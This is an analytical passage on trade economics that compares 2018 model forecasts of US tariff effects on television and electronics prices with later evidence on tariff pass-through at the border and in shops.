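Feenstra, Luck and colleagues call the elasticity of substitution between countries' goods (S in this section) one of the key parameters in international economics. Hillberry and Hummels ask which elasticities are right for a particular model, a question with no general answer. UNCTAD gives a usual range of 1 to 5 for GSIM.

Trade Partnership Worldwide began with elasticities from the Global Trade Analysis Project (GTAP), an academic network that maintains data and models for trade economists. It then lowered them for televisions and monitors. The reason was that Chinese sets were much cheaper than most of the alternatives. These were the average values of televisions imported in 2016:

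| Country | Average value per television |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | $134 |
| Thailand | $145 |
| China | $192 |
| Hong Kong | $206 |
| Mexico | $367 |
| Korea | $939 |
| Japan | $1,153 |

A $44 tariff won't make someone shopping for a $192 television buy a $1,153 one. The pattern was the same for monitors, which averaged $82 from China and $790 from Japan. However, monitors from Indonesia were cheaper than China's at $65, and those from Thailand were not much more expensive at $117.

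The argument is sound for Japan and Korea but weaker for Mexico. An average mixes large sets with small ones, so a country whose televisions average $367 may also make many $200 ones. The averages also describe what factories made before the tariff. A Mexican plant could start making smaller sets if the tariff made them profitable, and the study's adjustment partly rules that out.

Lowering S raises the forecast, which suited the trade groups that had commissioned the study. The effect was probably modest, since halving S in the miniature raises the forecast increase in the category price only from 3.8 to 4.4 percent. The study doesn't give the elasticities before or after the adjustment, so readers can't calculate the exact effect. The results do imply a minimum value for S. American television output rises by 1.1 percent, and if E is −2, American producers gain from more expensive Chinese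 sets only if S is above 2.

According to UNCTAD's handbook, modellers have few ways to check such choices. Simulations don't come with the diagnostic tests that statistical estimates do, so the only safeguard is to rerun the model over a range of elasticities. Trade Partnership Worldwide published one number for each result. A range of 2.9 to 4.4 percent would have been harder to quote, but it would have let readers see which assumption moved the result. Testing a model against what happened afterwards is a separate task, because other things changed along with the tariffs.

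### General-equilibrium models

GSIM leaves out everything beyond the market it covers. When tariffs on hundreds of products raise costs across American industry, they also change wages, incomes and the value of the dollar, and each of these affects what people pay for a television. A general-equilibrium model covers all the affected markets and solves them together. The usual one for trade policy is GTAP's standard model. Corong et al. (2017) describe it as comparative static, meaning it compares the economy before and after a change without tracing the path between them.

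Trade Partnership Worldwide used a model of this type for the tariffs in force or announced on November 1, 2018. It published the results in February 2019, so they count as a forecast only for List 3's 25 percent rate, which had not yet taken effect. The inputs included the American tariffs and metals quotas, other countries' retaliation against $124 billion of American exports, and an assumption that few spare workers were available.

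The consultants forecast that, one to three years after the tariffs began, American output would be 0.37 percent lower, exports 5.6 percent lower and employment 934,700 jobs lower. They attributed most of the fall in exports to America's own tariffs rather than foreign retaliation, because American firms that pay more for parts lose customers abroad. GSIM can't produce a result like that because the market for televisions contains no exporters of farm goods or footwear.

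The study's best-known number, an annual cost of $767 for a family of four, measures lost income, so it includes lower wages and profits along with higher prices. It equals the study's projected $62.3 billion fall in national income, divided by about 325 million people and multiplied by four. Baughman, however, told Congress that it was the extra money families would need to buy goods.

A general-equilibrium model of this kind is of little use for forecasting the price of a laptop. Its narrowest relevant category is a sector called "electronic equipment", in which laptops share one average price with televisions and circuit boards. In this scenario the tariff would apply to circuit boards but not to laptops, so a 3 percent rise in the sector's average price could come entirely from other goods. According to UNCTAD, general-equilibrium models account for links between markets but usually work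 with broad groups of goods, while partial-equilibrium models can be as detailed as the trade data.

A larger, general-equilibrium model can also estimate how tariffs change the dollar's value. When Americans buy fewer foreign goods, they need less foreign currency, which tends to raise the dollar and make every import cheaper. An analyst could add that change to a GSIM forecast, but the April 2018 study did not include it.

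### Macroeconomic models

Central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) use models built to forecast growth, inflation and interest rates from quarter to quarter or year to year. These models follow the economy over time, whereas trade models compare two equilibria. The forecasting models can also include effects that trade models leave out, such as firms delaying investment because they are nervous.

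The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2018* appeared on October 9, two weeks after List 3 took effect. It contained two forecasts that readers could easily confuse. The main, unconditional forecast was that world output would grow by 3.7 percent in both 2018 and 2019. This was 0.2 percentage points lower than the IMF had expected in April, partly because of trade measures that governments had adopted or approved by mid-September.

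The other was a conditional forecast of an all-out trade war. According to the South China Morning Post's *Trade war escalation will hit China harder than the US, IMF says*, the forecast assumed American tariffs on all imported cars and on a further $267 billion of Chinese goods, which would have extended tariffs to nearly everything China sold to the United States. Engineering News' *IMF cuts world economic growth forecasts* lists the other inputs: retaliation by trading partners, a loss of business confidence that reduces investment, and tighter financial conditions.

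With all of these, American output would be nearly 1 percent lower in 2019 and Chinese output 1.6 percent lower. World output would be more than 0.8 percent lower in 2020 and 0.4 percent lower in the long run. In its summary, the IMF attributed a large part of the fall to confidence and finance, which probably explains why the loss shrinks, since nervous firms eventually start investing again even though the tariffs stay.

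The IMF's scenario is hard to use as evidence about tariffs alone, because the IMF's economists assumed the size of the confidence shock in the model. If American output had fallen by 1 percent in 2019, either the tariffs or a stock market scare could have caused the fall, and the headline forecast would have matched it in both cases. The IMF warned that such modelling is imprecise and that the effect could be smaller or larger. The scenario as a whole can't be scored because it included the car and List 4B tariffs.

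The model cannot forecast laptop prices directly because it does not include laptops, but it could help forecast economic conditions that affect those prices. A recession would make shops more willing to discount, and a stronger dollar would make imported laptops cheaper, so a macroeconomic forecast might lower a price forecast even when the tariff raises it.

| | GSIM | General-equilibrium trade model | Macroeconomic model |
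|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | April 2018: Chinese televisions +23.0%, all televisions +4.1% | February 2019, for tariffs as of November 2018: US output −0.37% | October 2018: US output nearly 1% lower in 2019 |
| Main inputs | One tariff, each country's market share, three kinds of elasticity | All the new tariffs, retaliation, data on whole economies | Tariffs, retaliation, assumed shocks to confidence and finance |
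| Smallest unit | A group of customs codes | A sector such as electronic equipment | A country |
| Use for a laptop's price | A rise at the border, if the tariff and China's share are right | The dollar and wages, not the laptop | General inflation and demand, not the laptop |

Some forecasters used no model. The Economist Intelligence Unit's *Aftershock* (2019), which the International Chamber of Commerce commissioned, is based on a review of research and on interviews from August to October 2018. It forecast that tariff increases would "likely cause an uptick in inflation in the US", especially if the dollar weakened. That forecast is sensible and almost impossible to get wrong, because an increase in inflation of either a tenth of a point or a full point would fit it.

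Baughman also told Congress that her firm's results were consistent with those of other researchers, all of whom expected net losses. Some of that agreement comes from shared inputs. The April 2018 study started with GTAP's elasticities and adjusted them, and she said the later study used the same model as the US International Trade Commission. If GTAP's elasticity for electronics were too high, every forecast that relied on it would overstate how easily Americans could replace Chinese goods, and the forecasts would still agree.

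## Checking the forecasts against prices at the border

In April 2018, Trade Partnership Worldwide forecast that a 25 percent tariff would raise the prices of Chinese-made televisions, monitors, batteries and ink cartridges by 22.7 to 23.8 percent. Trade Partnership called these consumer prices, but they are border prices, so the forecast should be compared with what importers later paid.

Officials expected importers to pay much less, because they could turn to suppliers in other countries. For goods that kept coming from China, this implies that Chinese sellers had to match the prices of untaxed rivals. To keep a $100 device at $100 after a 25 percent tariff, a factory has to cut its price by 20 percent, to $80. Trade Partnership Worldwide's figures imply a cut of only 1 to 2 percent.

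The textbook case of a large buyer lies between the two, with foreign factories absorbing part of the tariff. How much they absorb depends on two elasticities, written here without minus signs:

importer's share of the tariff = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

If the elasticities of supply and demand are equal, buyer and seller split the tariff. A 25 percent tariff then lowers the factory's price by about 11 percent and raises the importer's cost by about 12 percent. In the two-supplier television example, American demand for Chinese sets had an elasticity of 2.8. For the tariff to raise the importer's cost by 23 percent in that case, the supply elasticity would have to be about 36, close to the 40 assumed in the example.

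In 2018, some evidence supported the textbook case. Amiti and colleagues cite earlier work in which foreign sellers lowered their prices when demand fell. They also cite research on exchange rates, in which import prices moved by about half as much as the currency, or about 30 percent as much in the United States. A forecaster who applied the American figure to the tariff would have predicted that prices at the border would rise by only 7 percent.

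### What importers paid

The best evidence comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which tracks the prices of the same imported items every month. In *Tariff Pass-Through at the Border and at the Store*, Cavallo, Gopinath and colleagues (2021) used about 836,000 of these records, from January 2005 to February 2020. They grouped goods by whether they came from China and whether the tariffs covered them. For four years before the tariffs, prices in all the groups drifted slightly downwards together. In the month each tariff began, the tariff-inclusive price of the goods it covered jumped by nearly the full tariff, while untaxed prices kept drifting.

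To measure the jump, Cavallo and colleagues related each month's change in the ex-tariff price to tariff changes in that month and the previous eleven. They allowed for a different inflation rate in each sector and a separate trend for Chinese goods. After a year, a 20 percent tariff had lowered the ex-tariff price by 1.1 percent and raised the importer's cost by 18.9 percent. When they also controlled for exchange rates and foreign producer prices, the small price cut disappeared.

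When nobody traded an item in a given month, the economists carried its last price forward. This makes prices look steadier than they may have been, which may tilt this result towards full pass-through.

Amiti and colleagues instead used customs records, which give the value and quantity of imports from each country in about 16,000 product categories. Dividing value by quantity gives an average price, called a unit value. With 1.6 million observations from 2017 and 2018, they estimated that a 10 percent tariff lowered the price foreign sellers received by about 0.1 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Fajgelbaum, Goldberg and colleagues used a different method and also found that importers bore the full cost of the tariffs.

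Unit values are average prices, so they fall if importers switch from ultra-high-definition monitors to standard ones in the same customs category, even if no monitor has become cheaper. The BLS records don't have this problem.

Later estimates for the same tariffs are somewhat lower. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026), in *Tariffs in 2025*, put the importers' share at 87 percent, using quarterly price changes from 2017 to 2019. Gopinath and Neiman compared December 2017 with December 2019 and got 80 percent, or 64 to 67 percent when they weighted goods by import value.

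Several features of Gopinath and Neiman's method could explain the gap. Their two-year window gave sellers more time to cut prices. They also did not adjust for changes common to all Chinese goods, so a general fall in Chinese export prices would look like a response to the tariffs. Their weights come from 2024 trade, by which time importers had moved many of the taxed purchases out of China.

### The 23 percent forecast

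To compare these results with the 2018 forecast, each one has to be converted to a 25 percent tariff. For Cavallo and colleagues, whose measured price response is −0.057, the calculation is:

border price = 1.25^(1 − 0.057) = 1.234

That is a rise of 23.4 percent. Their shortcut of subtracting the price cut from the tariff gives 23.6 percent. The table shows the other estimates calculated the same way.

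| Forecast or estimate | Rise in border price, 25% tariff | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese sellers match untaxed rivals | 0% | |
| Textbook case, equal elasticities | 11.8% | |
| Trade Partnership Worldwide, April 2018 | 22.7% to 23.8% | |
| Cavallo and colleagues | 23.4% | 22.2% to 24.7% |
| Amiti and colleagues | 24.7% | 23.4% to 25.9% |
| Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal | 21.4% | 18.3% to 24.7% |
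| Gopinath and Neiman, unweighted | 19.5% | 17.7% to 21.4% |
| Gopinath and Neiman, weighted by value | 15.2% | 10.7% to 20.0% |

The forecast differed from the BLS evidence by less than one percentage point, but it was about 8 points higher than Gopinath and Neiman's weighted estimate. The BLS result is more reliable for this purpose because it follows identical goods. Cavallo and colleagues also weighted their data by spending, though only across broad groups of goods, and still found that importers paid about 94 percent of the tariff. None of the estimates supports the idea that Chinese sellers would match the prices of untaxed rivals.

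The match is still weaker evidence for the forecast than it looks. The 23.4 percent is an average over all the Chinese goods the United States taxed, including furniture and machinery, so the figure for televisions could be different. The 15 percent tariff on televisions began in September 2019, so only the last six months of the BLS data cover it.

The simple assumption that importers would pay the whole tariff would have given a forecast of 25 percent, within two points of the BLS estimate. GSIM's more detailed calculation for Chinese goods was therefore only slightly more accurate. These estimates don't test GSIM's forecast for the whole television category.

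### Why most Chinese sellers held their prices

Gopinath and Neiman describe two reasons for a seller to cut its price after a tariff. If making fewer units lowers the cost of each one, the seller can afford a lower price. And if customers become more sensitive to price as a product gets dearer than its rivals, a smaller profit margin may earn more in total. They combine the two:

importer's share of the tariff = 1 ÷ (1 + cost response + margin response)

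When both responses are zero, the importer pays the whole tariff. If the importer pays 94 percent, the responses add up to only about 0.06.

How much sellers cut their prices seems to depend on the type of product. Cavallo and colleagues separated differentiated goods, which vary by maker and model, from undifferentiated ones such as farm products and commodities. Sellers of differentiated goods made no statistically significant price cut, while sellers of undifferentiated goods cut their prices by 27 percent of the tariff, so a 25 percent tariff would raise the importer's cost by about 18 percent instead of 24. Undifferentiated goods made up less than a tenth of the taxed imports, which is why the average is so close to full pass-through.

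When other countries retaliated, American exporters cut their prices by about a third of the foreign tariff within a year. More than half of the affected exports were undifferentiated goods. The customs evidence is less clear. Amiti and colleagues found no such cut, but their data end in December 2018. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal's monthly estimates show export prices about 5 percent lower after a year, so the cuts may have taken time.

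Cavallo and colleagues suggest that importers also struggled to find other suppliers that could deliver large quantities of the goods they bought from China. This is plausible, but evidence from the 2025 tariffs gives it little support. Gopinath and Neiman found no clear relationship between a sector's pass-through in 2025 and how concentrated its suppliers were. China supplied nearly 80 percent of imported toys and games, and importers paid essentially the whole tariff on them, but they paid about the same share in many sectors with a wide choice of suppliers.

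Uncertainty about the tariffs could have pushed prices either way. Amiti and colleagues suggest that sellers may have kept their prices up because they feared they couldn't raise them again if the tariffs ended. Nicita (2019), in the UNCTAD research paper *Trade and trade diversion effects of United States tariffs on China*, cites the opposite argument, that a seller who expects a tariff to be temporary should cut its price to keep competitors from moving in. Sellers' prices were steady, which fits the first argument better, but exchange rates are also uncertain, and import prices respond to them quite differently than to tariffs.

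### Tariffs and exchange rates

Cavallo and colleagues estimated that when the dollar falls by 10 percent, import prices rise by about 2.2 percent within a year. By the same estimate, a 20 percent rise in the dollar would save importers 4.4 percent, far less than the 18.9 percent that a 20 percent tariff costs them. Gopinath and Neiman report that the dollar rose about 8 percent against the renminbi from early 2018 to late 2020, roughly as much as the average tariff that customs collected on Chinese goods. At the rate Cavallo and colleagues estimated, that rise would have lowered import prices by less than 2 percent, so a forecast that a weaker renminbi would cancel the tariffs would have been wrong.

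Dollar pricing is part of the reason. More than 94 percent of the US trade that the BLS tracks is invoiced in dollars, so a weaker renminbi doesn't lower the importer's bill unless the seller cuts its dollar price. A new tariff doesn't automatically change the seller's dollar price either, but the importer has to pay the tax on top of it. Many exporters also buy parts priced in dollars, and those parts don't get cheaper when the exporter's own currency falls.

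That can't be the whole explanation. In Gopinath and Neiman's framework, the exchange-rate response equals the tariff response multiplied by the share of the seller's costs in its own currency. If importers pay 94 percent of a tariff, a 22 percent exchange-rate response implies a share of only 23 percent, which seems too low for most exporters. Firms may also expect currency movements to reverse and tariffs to last. If so, exchange-rate estimates are a poor guide to the effects of tariffs, even when the two changes are the same size.

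### Steel and the hint of later price cuts

The later results for steel were different. With another year of trade records, Amiti, Redding and Weinstein found that importers were paying only about half of the steel tariff a year after it began. Cavallo and colleagues found nearly full pass-through for steel in the BLS records, so the size of the exporters' price cut is uncertain. Some cut would fit the Cavallo team's finding on undifferentiated goods, since importers can often directly compare standard steel from different mills.

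Nicita found a possible sign of wider price cuts by Chinese sellers in the second quarter of 2019. Their prices were about 7 percent lower on Lists 1 and 2, and about 9 percent lower on List 3, than on similar untaxed goods. Their prices had shown no response to the tariffs in earlier quarters. He warned that unit values are unreliable and that more data were needed to confirm the result.

The tariff rates also don't easily explain the pattern. Goods on Lists 1 and 2 faced a 25 percent tariff, but most List 3 goods that arrived that quarter still paid 10 percent because of their shipping dates. A 9 percent price cut on List 3 goods would have offset almost the whole 10 percent tariff, while sellers facing 25 percent made a smaller cut. The fall seems more likely to reflect a shift towards cheaper products within customs categories. The BLS records, which run for another eight months, show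 no comparable fall.

### The 2025 tariffs

According to The Fiscal Times' *Americans Are Paying About 90% of the Cost of Trump's Tariffs* (2026), Trump and his officials insisted that foreign exporters were bearing the burden of the 2025 tariffs.

Amiti and three co-authors tested this in *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs* with the method they had used for 2018. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, summarises their results. Hinz and colleagues at Germany's Kiel Institute did the same in *America's Own Goal* (2026), using more than 25 million shipments worth about $4 trillion, according to the trade publication SGI Europe. Freund's *Tariff Incidence and Market Power* is the main dissent.

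| Study of the 2025 tariffs | Importers' share |
|---|---|
| *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs* | 94% from January to August, 86% by November |
| *America's Own Goal* | 96% |
| Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal | 90%, or 80% to 100% with other controls and time spans |
| Gopinath and Neiman | 94% in the working paper, 92% in the published article |
| Freund | 53%, weighted by value |

Gopinath and Neiman also checked the BLS price indices. In the year to September 2025, the average tariff on Chinese goods rose by 28 percentage points, while the price of those goods, excluding the tariff, fell by 2.5 percent. After adjusting for the earlier price trend, they estimated that importers paid 94 percent of the tariff, the same share Cavallo and colleagues had found for 2018–2019.

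Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal's lowest figure, 80 percent, comes from controlling for everything that changed in each country in each quarter. Because the 2025 tariffs were largely set country by country, these controls account for 82 percent of the variation in tariffs, compared with 52 percent in 2018–2019. That leaves little variation for estimating the effect.

Freund argues that the other economists count a product with a few hundred dollars of imports as heavily as passenger cars. WITA's *Foreign exporters absorbed nearly half of the 2025 US tariff shock*, a repost of Freund's column, reports that the top 1 percent of product codes make up more than half of imports by value. With the data weighted by value, foreign sellers absorbed 47 percent of the 2025 tariffs. The largest supplier of each product absorbed up to 70 percent, and suppliers with market shares below about 4 percent absorbed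 nothing. If this is right, a forecast of full pass-through would be furthest off for goods that come mainly from one country, as laptops did in 2019.

Weighting alone doesn't explain the difference, though. Gopinath and Neiman's own value-weighted estimates for 2025 are 88 to 91 percent. Those estimates are imprecise, but the lower one's margin of 62 to 114 percent excludes Freund's 53 percent.

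The disagreement is clearest for toys. Freund calculates that Chinese sellers of toys and dolls cut their prices by 22 percent and absorbed about 80 percent of the tariff. In Gopinath and Neiman's BLS data, the price of imported toys and games, excluding the tariff, hardly changed. Since China supplied nearly 80 percent of these imports, a 22 percent cut should have lowered the average price by about 17 percent.

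Both results could be correct if importers had switched to cheaper toys, because unit values would fall while the price of each toy stayed the same. Ahn and colleagues found this kind of switching in 2025, according to Durante and York's *Exporters Bore Higher Share of the 2025 Tariffs than Previously Estimated*, which notes that Freund's controls remove some of it but may not remove all. The BLS figure is therefore the better guide for a forecast of what the same product will cost.

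### The objection from smaller orders

Ganapati and Hottman raise a different objection to the 2018–2019 results. Durante and York report that they put the importers' share at 60 percent after allowing for lost economies of scale. A tariff cuts American orders, so factories make and ship smaller batches, which raises the cost of each unit. A seller that then holds its price steady is absorbing that extra cost, even though the customs data show no price cut.

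Suppose a factory sells a device for $100 before a 25 percent tariff. If it makes smaller batches, it needs to charge $110 to earn its usual profit, but it keeps charging $100. The importer pays $125 with the tariff, which is $15 more than the $110 the device would have cost in small batches without one. By this measure, the importer bears $15 of the $25 tariff, or 60 percent.

These numbers are invented to match the result. The importer still pays $125 in this example, so the objection matters little for price forecasts. Bai, Jaccard and Stumpner (2025), in *Tariff Pass-through into Retail Prices*, make the same point and keep full pass-through at the border as their starting point for studying shop prices. Ganapati and Hottman's argument does change the estimate of how much the tariff hurts the foreign seller.

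### Electronics

The 2018–2019 averages do not show what happened to electronics. For 2025, Gopinath and Neiman report results by sector, adjusted for earlier price trends. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Imports, year to September 2025 | Rise in tariff | Importers' share | Implied change in ex-tariff price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio and video equipment | 14.2 points | 97% | −0.4% |
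| Communications equipment | 9.7 points | 44% | −5.4% |
| Semiconductors and components | 7.0 points | 134% | +2.4% |

The result for audio and video equipment, which includes televisions, supports Trade Partnership Worldwide's 2018 forecast of near-full pass-through. The share above 100 percent for semiconductors means sellers' prices rose along with the tariff. That could reflect strong demand for chips, so it doesn't show that the tariff raised prices by more than its own amount.

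The evidence that sellers absorbed the tariff on communications equipment, which includes phones and routers, is weak, although the case looks clear at first. Elsewhere in the same paper, Gopinath and Neiman put the tariff that importers of this equipment were paying in September 2025 at only 3 percent, probably because purchases had shifted towards goods and countries with lower tariffs. If sellers cut their prices by 5 percent when the average tariff was 3 percent, something other than the tariff must have lowered prices too.

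The 2025 tariffs may provide little more evidence about computers and phones. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal found that by December 2025, computers and telecommunications equipment were entering the United States essentially duty-free.

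## Checking the forecasts against prices in shops

Trade Partnership Worldwide's forecast of a 23 percent rise in the price of Chinese-made televisions came close to the average rise at the border, but the first detailed study of shop prices found hardly any change. A reassessment in July 2026 found a rise of about 7 percent for a tariff of the same size. The results differ mostly because the two studies treat a shop's replacement of one product with another differently.

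### Two retailers and 90,000 products

Official consumer price indexes are poorly suited to measuring the effect of a tariff on China because each one averages taxed and untaxed goods. Cavallo and colleagues instead collected daily online prices from two of the ten largest American retailers, and they also knew each product's country of origin. They matched more than 90,000 products to customs codes, mostly with software, and found that 36,000 were Chinese goods in taxed categories.

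After a year, a 20 percent tariff had raised the shop price of a taxed Chinese product by only 0.7 percent relative to untaxed products in the same sector. Importers were paying 18.9 percent more for such goods, so Cavallo and colleagues concluded that retailers were absorbing much of the cost by accepting lower profit margins.

In *Tariff Passthrough at the Border and at the Store*, a set of conference slides on the same project, Cavallo, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) assumed that the import cost makes up half the shop price. On that assumption, full pass-through to shoppers would have raised shop prices by 9.4 percent, but the measured rise was 0.7 percent.

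Some of the shortfall may be measurement error, because the two groups look more alike than they are when the software puts a taxed product in an untaxed category. The slides show a rise of 1.5 percent for products with more reliable codes. The rise is 3.2 percent, or a third of full pass-through, for goods that one retailer imported itself and supplied the customs codes for.

Retailers could also have hidden the tariff's effect by raising all their prices a little, and some large chains said they were doing this. Canada had not taxed these Chinese goods, so Cavallo and colleagues compared 2,436 identical products that one of the retailers sold in both countries. Prices rose only slightly faster in the United States. Bai and colleagues later found in other data that chains that sold more of the taxed goods raised their prices for untaxed goods more than other chains did, but the difference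 was less than 1 percent.

Importing goods before the tariffs took effect gave the retailers some protection. Shipping records show that their imports from China held at about 70,000 tons a month until August 2017, when the US government took the first step towards the Section 301 investigation. Imports then jumped, almost a year before the first China tariff, and jumped again once the administration announced the tariffs. A retailer with plenty of untaxed stock can avoid raising prices for a while, so Cavallo and colleagues expected shoppers or Chinese sellers to bear more of the cost later, but their price data end in early 2020.

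The size of the tariff also seemed to matter. Prices of handbags and bicycles did not rise sharply in the first months of List 3, when the tariff was 10 percent, but were climbing unusually fast by the time it reached 25 percent. Across the two retailers' goods, prices responded far more to 25 percent tariffs than to 10 percent ones, though Cavallo and colleagues had only eight months of data for that comparison.

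On these figures, Trump's August 2019 claim that consumers had felt "virtually none" of the effect described shop prices better than a forecast of 23 percent did. Officials said this was because Chinese sellers were paying the tariffs, but American companies were paying most of them.

### Washing machines

Washing machines were the main exception. Flaaen, Hortaçsu and Tintelnot (2020), in *The Production Relocation and Price Effects of US Trade Policy*, found that the 2018 tariffs raised washer prices by nearly 12 percent. Dryer prices rose by as much, although no tariff applied to dryers. The American Economic Association's *The spillover effects of trade wars* (2020) reports increases of about $86 per washer and $92 per dryer.

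Shoppers usually buy washers and dryers together, and shops price them about the same. Flaaen explains that sellers kept the prices matched, which spread the washer tariff over both machines. American brands such as Whirlpool also raised their prices, although the tariff did not apply to them. Counting all these increases, shoppers paid between 108 and 225 percent of the tariff.

Shoppers' added costs can exceed 100 percent of the tariff revenue when sellers also raise prices on machines the tariff doesn't cover. Suppose four households each buy a washer and a dryer, and two of the washers are imports that now carry a $50 tariff. The government collects $100. If sellers raise the price of all eight machines by $20, shoppers pay $160 more, or 160 percent of the tariff revenue. The actual gap was much wider, because the tariffs cost shoppers about $1.5 billion a year and raised $82 million.

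The effects of the 2016 washer duties would have been a poor guide for forecasting those of the 2018 washer tariffs. In 2016 the United States put duties only on washers from China, which then supplied 80 percent of washer imports. Manufacturers moved production to other countries, and prices hardly changed. They couldn't avoid the 2018 tariffs this way because those covered nearly every country. The China tariffs of 2018 and 2019 looked more like the 2016 duties, which may be one reason shop prices rose so little. The 2025 tariffs, on nearly all countries, looked more like the 2018 washer tariffs.

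The matched prices of washers and dryers also matter for technology prices, because game consoles and games are sold together too. A forecast that covers only the taxed product would miss any price increase on the other.

### Replacement products and smaller packs

Bai and colleagues re-examined the 2018–2019 tariffs using monthly scanner data from 68 retail chains from 2017 to 2020. They compared prices of Chinese goods with prices of goods from other countries, in List 3 categories and in categories that were never taxed, before and after the tariffs. For every 10 percentage points of tariff, the price of taxed goods per unit of weight or volume rose by 2.9 percent.

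The result depends on how they follow prices. They measured the same tariffs in three ways:

| What they followed | Price rise per 10% of tariff |
|---|---|
| All barcodes, each for as long as it was on sale | 0.0% |
| Only barcodes on sale throughout the four years | 1.4% |
| Average price per unit weight of one maker's goods of one type in one chain | 2.9% |

The first row reproduces Cavallo and colleagues' near-zero result. The third row differs because it includes the price change when a new product replaces an old one. Suppose a shop sells a 10-ounce bottle of Chinese-made hand soap for $5.00. After the tariff, the maker replaces it with a 9.7-ounce bottle at $5.17. Neither barcode's price changes, so a researcher who tracks prices by barcode finds no increase, but the price per ounce has risen almost 7 percent.

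Bai and colleagues' estimates imply that a 25 percent tariff made packs about 3 percent smaller and raised the price per pack by about 3 percent, so just under half of the rise in price per unit weight came from smaller packs. Sales volumes fell by about 17 percent relative to untaxed goods, which would be surprising if shoppers had seen no price increase.

The replacements may have cost more because they were better products. A tariff can drive the cheapest goods off the shelves, which raises the average price without making any one product more expensive. Bai and colleagues can't observe quality directly, so they looked for signs that makers had deliberately shrunk packs. In categories that came in many sizes before the tariff, packs shrank by 2 percent per 10 percent of tariff. In categories with little variety in size, they shrank by 0.4 percent and makers raised the price per pack instead.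 The total price rise per unit weight was similar in both. This pattern is consistent with sellers passing on the cost in whichever way was easier, and better quality would not easily explain it. The average pack-size estimate is only marginally significant, so the half-and-half split is approximate.

Retailers' bargaining power may account for some of the remaining difference between the two studies. When a chain bought a large share of a small maker's output, the price per unit weight did not rise. When a large maker sold through a chain that bought little of its output, the price rose 4.3 percent for every 10 percent of tariff. The two retailers in the earlier study were among the biggest in the country, so their prices probably rose less than those of a typical shop.

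The estimate also fell between drafts, from 4.4 percent for every 10 percent of tariff in December 2025 to 2.9 percent seven months later. The earlier figure comes from that version's abstract, reproduced in The Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2026).

### Full pass-through in dollars

Shop prices rose 2.9 percent for a 10 percent tariff, a pass-through of 29 percent. Bai and colleagues argue that this is close to full pass-through in dollars, with shops absorbing little of the tariff, because foreign costs are a small share of these goods' shop prices. They estimated that share by dividing the average customs value per unit of weight in 2017 by the average shop price per unit of weight, for the same type of product from the same country. It averaged 30 percent for all imports and 32 percent for imports from China.

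At 32 percent, a product that sells for $100 cost $32 at the border. A 25 percent tariff adds $8, and a shop that passes on exactly $8 charges $108. The measured response gives:

shop price = 1.25^0.293 = 1.068

The price therefore rises from $100 to about $106.80, and shoppers pay $6.80 of the $8, or 85 percent. Bai and colleagues instead compare the percentage responses, dividing 0.293 by the 0.30 average for all imports, and get almost 1. By either measure, the shop keeps most of its dollar margin. If it passes on the whole $8, the margin is still $68 but falls from 68 to 63 percent of the price, so profits can look squeezed in company accounts.

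Full pass-through is the middle of a wide range. For a 25 percent tariff, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 3.6 percent price rise to a 10.0 percent rise, so shoppers could have paid anything from 45 percent of the $8 to more than all of it. The cost share is also rough, because customs records and scanner data don't identify the same products. Prices rose more for goods with a high foreign cost share, as expected, but the relationship was about half as strong as full pass-through would produce. Bai and colleagues attribute this to noise in their cost shares.

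The table uses the same formula to calculate the effect of a 25 percent tariff on Chinese goods under each estimate. The third row is the forecast multiplied by a foreign cost share of 32 percent.

| Estimate | What it measures | Price rise |
|---|---|---|
| Trade Partnership Worldwide, April 2018 | Forecast border price of Chinese-made televisions | 23.0% |
| Cavallo and colleagues, border | What importers paid for the same goods over time | 23.4% |
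| The 2018 forecast, converted | Shop price, if shops add only the dollars of tariff | 7.4% |
| Bai and colleagues, per unit weight | Shop price including replacements and smaller packs | 6.8% |
| Cavallo and colleagues, most reliable codes | Shop price of goods one retailer imported itself | 3.6% |
| Bai and colleagues, lasting barcodes | Shop price of products on sale throughout | 3.1% |
| Cavallo and colleagues, main estimate | Online price of each product at two retailers | 0.8% |

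As a forecast of shop prices, 23 percent was more than three times even the 2026 estimate. Multiplying it by a foreign cost share would have removed most of the error.

The right cost share for a television could be quite different. Chinese sets averaged $192 at the border in 2016, and the forecast added $44. That is a rise of 7 percent if the average set sold for $600 in shops, or 11.5 percent if it sold for $384. Bai and colleagues' data can't show which is closer, because they come mainly from grocery, drug and general stores and cover food, toiletries and household goods, with hardly any electronics. Price per ounce is also not a useful measure for laptops. Their evidence about replacement may apply better to electronics, since makers replace their models often.

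### Why technology prices kept falling

Electronics prices were falling before the tariffs because new models are better than old ones and each model gets cheaper as it ages. Price indexes handle these two causes differently.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts its consumer price indexes for changes in quality. When a television, computer or phone in its sample goes off the market, the agency picks a replacement and estimates how much the differences in features are worth. Suppose a $420 television with a larger screen replaces a $400 one, and the larger screen is worth $50 to buyers. The agency subtracts the $50 and compares $370 with $400, so the index falls by 7.5 percent while the price on the shelf rises by 5 percent. If $15 of the $420 came from a tariff, the index would have fallen by about 11 percent without it, so the tariff's effect shows up only as a smaller fall.

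The official price index for televisions fell by more than 10 percent a year in 2018 and 2019, and the index for phones also fell. These declines don't show that tariffs had no effect on prices, because the new tariff never applied to phones and applied to televisions only from September 2019, a few months before the pandemic changed demand for home electronics.

Even if sellers had passed on the tariff dollar for dollar, the effect would have been hard to see in the television price index. If Chinese sets make up a fifth of spending and the import cost is half the shop price, a 15 percent tariff raises the price of a Chinese set by 7.5 percent and the average price of all sets by 1.5 percent. An index that falls by 15 percent a year drops that much in a little over a month.

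Online price trackers have the opposite weakness. *Tracking the Short-Run Price Impact of U.S. Tariffs* (Cavallo, Llamas and Vazquez, 2025) follows each product from the day it appears and does not link it to its successor. Many electronics launch at a high price and are then discounted, so this kind of index drifts down even when the next model launches at the same price as the last. It also misses any tariff cost that the maker includes in a new model's launch price, and launch is probably the easiest time to raise the price of a phone or laptop.

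### The 2025 tariffs

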